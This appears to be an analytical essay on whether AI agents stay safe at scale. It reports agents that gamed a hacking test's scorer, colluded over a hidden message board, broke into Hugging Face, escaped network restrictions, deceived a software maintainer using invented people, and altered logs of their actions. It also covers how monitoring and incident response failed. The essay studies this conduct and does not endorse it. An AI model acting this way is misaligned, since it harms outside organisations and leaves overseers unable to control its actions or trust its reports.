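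On this evidence, Byrnes is mostly right about ordinary reward training in small models. Yue, Venhoff, Cai and their colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, which developers had trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, so the findings may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Byrnes has said he might be confused if a reward-trained model produced things that the original model had practically no chance of producing (on the order of 10⁻¹⁰⁰), even with the cleverest sampling.

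Even if he is right about ability, reward-trained models may not behave like people. An imitator that takes a harmful action once in 256 attempts can already perform it, and reward training can make it the usual choice. Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes the same process, in which an agent needs no new abilities to become dangerous and only has to make a very rare behaviour common.

### The sealed box

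Byrnes expects imitation to reach its limits eventually. To explain why, he imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of subjective years, and asks whether they could develop new sciences and industries, as people did between 30,000 BC and today.

If the models' parameters stay fixed and they store their discoveries as text, Byrnes thinks they will fail, because language models struggle with large bodies of connected ideas that were absent from their training. If their parameters change, they need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seems right would let mistakes pile up until the system went badly wrong. He concludes that the models would have to test ideas against some objective, and that centuries of training on it would overwhelm what they had learned from people, including their niceness.

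The human share of training material could shrink quickly in calendar time. At 100 times human speed, ten subjective centuries take ten years. If each of those centuries adds as much training material as the entire human record did, human material ends up as one part in eleven, or about 9%. It might keep more influence than its share suggests, because it came first and could affect how the models interpret everything later.

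A commenter made a similar point about people, who interpret new experiences through their existing values and often strengthen those values in the process. A model could check each update against its existing character, and developers could keep adding training in good character so that its share of all training never shrank towards zero. The commenter thought this approach had a better than even chance of producing nice AIs, but was more nervous about superintelligence. The argument is a good answer to the claim that dilution must be total. However, a model that has drifted slightly will judge the next update by slightly worse standards.

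In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, another of Byrnes's posts, a reader questioned whether models need to change their parameters to keep learning. The reader argued that they can write explanations for their own later use, and that reward training could teach them to write good ones. Byrnes replied that a model has to read its notes "with fresh eyes" for every token it produces. Its fixed number of layers limits the steps it can take to understand them, and he thinks these are too few to get from matrices to more advanced ideas if it was trained on neither. He suggests training a model on data without any linear algebra, giving it textbooks on the subject, and asking questions that go beyond them. He strongly predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

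The same reader doubted that AIs need to learn this deeply to automate AI research, since existing fields supply most of the ideas. This may be the most important objection for the near future. A company that sells legal or engineering work needs models that can learn a job over a few weeks, which would dilute the human material very little. But if models that learn for months do better work than models that operators reset every week, companies will be tempted to lengthen the period, and there will be no obvious point at which to stop.

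### Models that compete for an audience

A training objective can change a model's behaviour long before it outweighs what the model learned from human data. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, another language model simulated 20 people, who each chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts about both versions.

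Strictly speaking, this is still imitation, because the model learns to predict a text, but it is a text that the model wrote and the audience chose. The table shows results for the second method. The middle column gives how far above 50% the trained model's win rate against the untrained version was, and the last column gives how often a separate model found false or misleading claims.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | False or misleading text, before and after |
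|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both became more common. The one improvement was in the accuracy of Llama's posts. The models made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Some of these claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gains in persuasion were not limited to the simulated audience.

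Most of these changes are only one or two points, but the number of copies matters here too. If copies of Qwen published a million posts a day, the change in the table would make about 31,000 more of them false.

Buyers in the simulated market also never received the product, so none could find that the case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review. Real competition can reward honesty when customers can check what they were told, so the experiment is best read as a warning about markets where they can't. Fast copies could create more of those markets by producing claims faster than anyone can check them.

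### Who pays for supervision

El and Zou note that the public usually bears the harm from deception, unless a court holds the company liable. The same imbalance affects how closely users watch their AI systems. Suppose an action has a one in a million chance of doing $10 million of damage, and a human check that would catch the problem costs $2. The expected damage is $10, so the check is worth it for society. But if the user would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the check saves the user $1 on average and costs $2.

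A user who pays for the check anyway may lose business to rivals who don't. If running the AI costs 10 cents per action, checking every action makes the service 21 times as expensive as theirs. The problem is worse at Hanson's wages, because a copy that earns at most four times its running cost can't pay for much human attention. Something similar may already be happening in software, since human review became less common at the company that doubled its output with AI.

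Liability can change this calculation. If the user had to pay for all the damage, the $2 check would save $10 on average, and rivals who skipped it would face the same liability. This works best when a court can trace the damage and the company can afford to pay for it. It is much less effective against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, or against small falsehoods spread over millions of posts.

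### When companies held back

Companies sometimes give up an advantage for safety. OpenAI paused some of the reward training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run of reward training stayed on hold until 28 August.

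In September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company then said it would pause all other tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters explained in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

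Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

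OpenAI's decisions are better evidence than a pledge, because the company gave up training time and a product. But it acted after a break-in, an escape and a failed test, which were all hard to ignore. Gradual changes like those described by Hanson and by El and Zou might go unnoticed. A workforce that became slightly more obedient with each round of selection would probably look like an improvement to its operator. To notice the change, the operator would have to preserve the original imitator, or the original people, and keep comparing the latest copies with them.

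## What large groups of AI agents did with little supervision in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had gone through reward training, so they weren't pure imitators. But the attack is still some of the best evidence so far on whether good behaviour in one agent carries over to many, because so many agents, nearly all running on the same model, acted with hardly anyone watching.

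Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the break-in, the warnings before it and the training of the models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. The company let them use its models for free and could redact private information from their report.

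### How isolated agents became a group

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, so those tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, but its agents rarely gave up on any of them. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that it could leave notes in an internal service that supplied software to the agents, and posted a request for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the notes as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

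Agents with impossible tasks tried to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right code for any task without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they got the code. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it, when they could have had perfect scores within a day. The mistake was hard for them to discover because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. The error was shared on a large scale, with copies of the same model drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same document.

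Their search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working login details on the public internet and posted them on the board. Other agents broke in the next day. In under 13 hours, the group went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access to several.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them cared more about learning how the scorer worked. Wijk's team used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, which means most were classified as having both interests. The team didn't have time to check these classifications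 closely.

Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Even if he is right, this restraint did little to protect Hugging Face, which had intruders in its production systems for three days.

### What the other 500 did

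Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack and 500 didn't, but few of those 500 seem to have refused. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. The other 450 or so that didn't take part must have stopped running before the attack, arrived after it started, or found the board only shortly beforehand. Wijk and colleagues don't report separately what these agents did.

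Clear objections were very rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided against shutting them down because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen login details. A third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher from a hijacked account, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea.

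Wijk and colleagues also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human. They found three to six such agents, and none of them warned one. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there.

The veto did more good than the refusal because it stopped another agent from acting. The agent that stayed out of the attack told nobody outside the group, so hundreds of others carried on. Refusals can protect people from a large population of copies only if at least some of the copies that refuse are able and willing to stop the rest or raise an alarm.

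The investigators may have missed some objections. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without using AI.

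### Whether the group changed its members

Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed a way in. Some agents cited others' conduct as a reason to join. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This counts against Matolcsi's idea that fresh copies would keep a society honest. Many agents discovered the board while the attack was under way and joined very quickly, without having been gradually compromised first. However, nobody had asked them to look out for misconduct, which would be the job of Matolcsi's observers. His plan also starts with copies of someone decent, and it's doubtful that these agents were decent to begin with.

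OpenAI's agents had often misbehaved when working alone. In May, during training, an agent couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get around the restrictions on its internet access. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. The page didn't allow this, so the agent took full control of its machine and changed the time directly. So being in a group probably added more to the agents' abilities than to their willingness to misbehave, though nobody has rerun the test without the message board to check.

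Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. Over four days, the agents also developed personal mailboxes, a way to tell others to hold off, and digital signatures, which they adopted after one agent accidentally impersonated another. This organisation looks rather like the flexible hierarchy that Cohen wanted imitators to set up for themselves, although it didn't always work well. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it.

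The agents' behavior also depended on their circumstances. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to reach the board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that giving its agents the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during this test more than a hundredfold.

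The effect of a hundredfold reduction on a group is hard to predict. It might leave seven attackers instead of 700, which could still be enough, because a single agent found the login details that started the attack. Or it might prevent the attack altogether, because the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries.

### The British institute's 122 runs

A smaller set of tests in the same month gives a better idea of how agents behave outside large groups. AISI, the British institute that evaluated Astra, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

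In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
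|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The other five models didn't misbehave, but 44 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of over 6%. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they weren't independent.

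AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

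Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits both this and the Hugging Face attack, because a genie in a story grants the wish but ignores what the person obviously meant.

AISI's agents also began to cooperate without anyone planning it. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts, much as new copies in Matolcsi's society would inherit what earlier ones wrote.

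### How long people took to respond

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and they found that agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and investigators then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

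Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of agents communicating with one another. Alarms had already gone off and people had investigated them, so better alarms would not have been enough.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. By then the most important coordinating agents had been inactive for over a week, apparently because something outside the group had stopped them.

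AISI responded much faster once it noticed a problem. Its security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the misconduct had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked.

The longest delay involved a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. An agent gained access to it on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At 50 times human speed, the agents could have done eleven and a half years of work in that time.

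At least six weeks of the Medicare delay passed before OpenAI knew. OpenAI then took somewhere between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. Faster monitors could shorten only the first period. To shorten the second, a company needs to decide in advance whom it will tell and how soon, since the people affected can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard about.

The agents' reasoning stayed readable throughout the Hugging Face attack. They were often blunt about wanting to cheat, and the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their chains of thought. But they did learn to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were all small and obvious experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The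 agents' reasoning helped people understand the attack afterwards, but nobody read it in time to prevent the attack.

### Ordinary successes and missing denominators

Large groups of agents also did a lot of useful work in 2026. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI agents to port it in 11 days. He was the only engineer and used about 50 workflows to organise the agents' work. The port came to 535,496 lines of code, so he would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour without sleeping to read every line in that time. Anthropic has run roughly 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform, about 25 times as many as used the message board in July.

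These are good reasons to doubt that large groups of agents inevitably go wrong. However, a port is unusually easy to supervise, because engineers can run the old and new programs and compare the results. Agents can also finish a port honestly. The agents on the message board mostly had work that they couldn't do, and they treated the automatic check as an obstacle. A company that wants its agents to behave like Sumner's should probably make sure that its tasks are possible and that agents have an acceptable way to give up.

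We can't reliably calculate how often large groups misbehave from the successes and incidents, because most of the numbers needed are missing. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how many agents it launched in July. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total if it launched 20,000, and under 1% if it launched 90,000. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share was over 90%. The lower percentages mostly reflect how many agents never found the board, so we can infer little from them about how those agents would have behaved if they had found it.

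To estimate a failure rate for Anthropic's platform, an outsider would need to know more than the number of agents. They would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed, how often the agents had a real opportunity to do harm, how much of the work anybody checked, and what the checks found. If the 30,000 agents each completed ten tasks a day for a month without a serious failure, that would be strong evidence of a rate below one in three million for tasks of that kind. An absence of reported failures would be much weaker evidence if nobody had looked for them.

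The public record is also not a fair sample of what large groups of agents did. A break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet, and an engineer who ports a famous program in 11 days has good reason to announce it. People have little reason to publish an account of a thousand agents that did mediocre work and harmed no one.

### Which faults look human

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are weak evidence about how pure imitators would behave. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. During that training, agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating. One was rewarded for copying a piece of software it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. An imitator would not be rewarded for cheating,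 although it might still copy people who cheat.

Wijk and colleagues didn't study how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misconduct like this can be traced to particular rounds of reward training. Until someone finds out, it would be wrong to blame everything on reward training, because people have some of the same faults. Many people have gone along with something they knew was wrong because their colleagues were doing it, or have seen a problem and decided that reporting it was someone else's job. An AI that imitates people well could learn both habits from them.

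Other behaviour was less human. Few people would spend days on an impossible test question and then break into another company to find out how the examiners mark it. The agents were also willing to end their own runs to benefit the group. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. One agent that agreed wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it may have had little to lose. Shulman expected groups of copies to develop this willingness through selection and training, and in these agents it appeared within days.

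The group's silence is harder to classify. If 533 different people had learned of the attack and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that none would report it is 0.99⁵³³, or about 0.5%. Silence from 533 copies of one person would be much less surprising, because they would share the same reasons for keeping quiet. The agents also had no obvious way to contact anyone, which would have discouraged people as well. But if a company replaced these agents with faithful copies of one person, a report would still depend on whether that person was willing to speak up.
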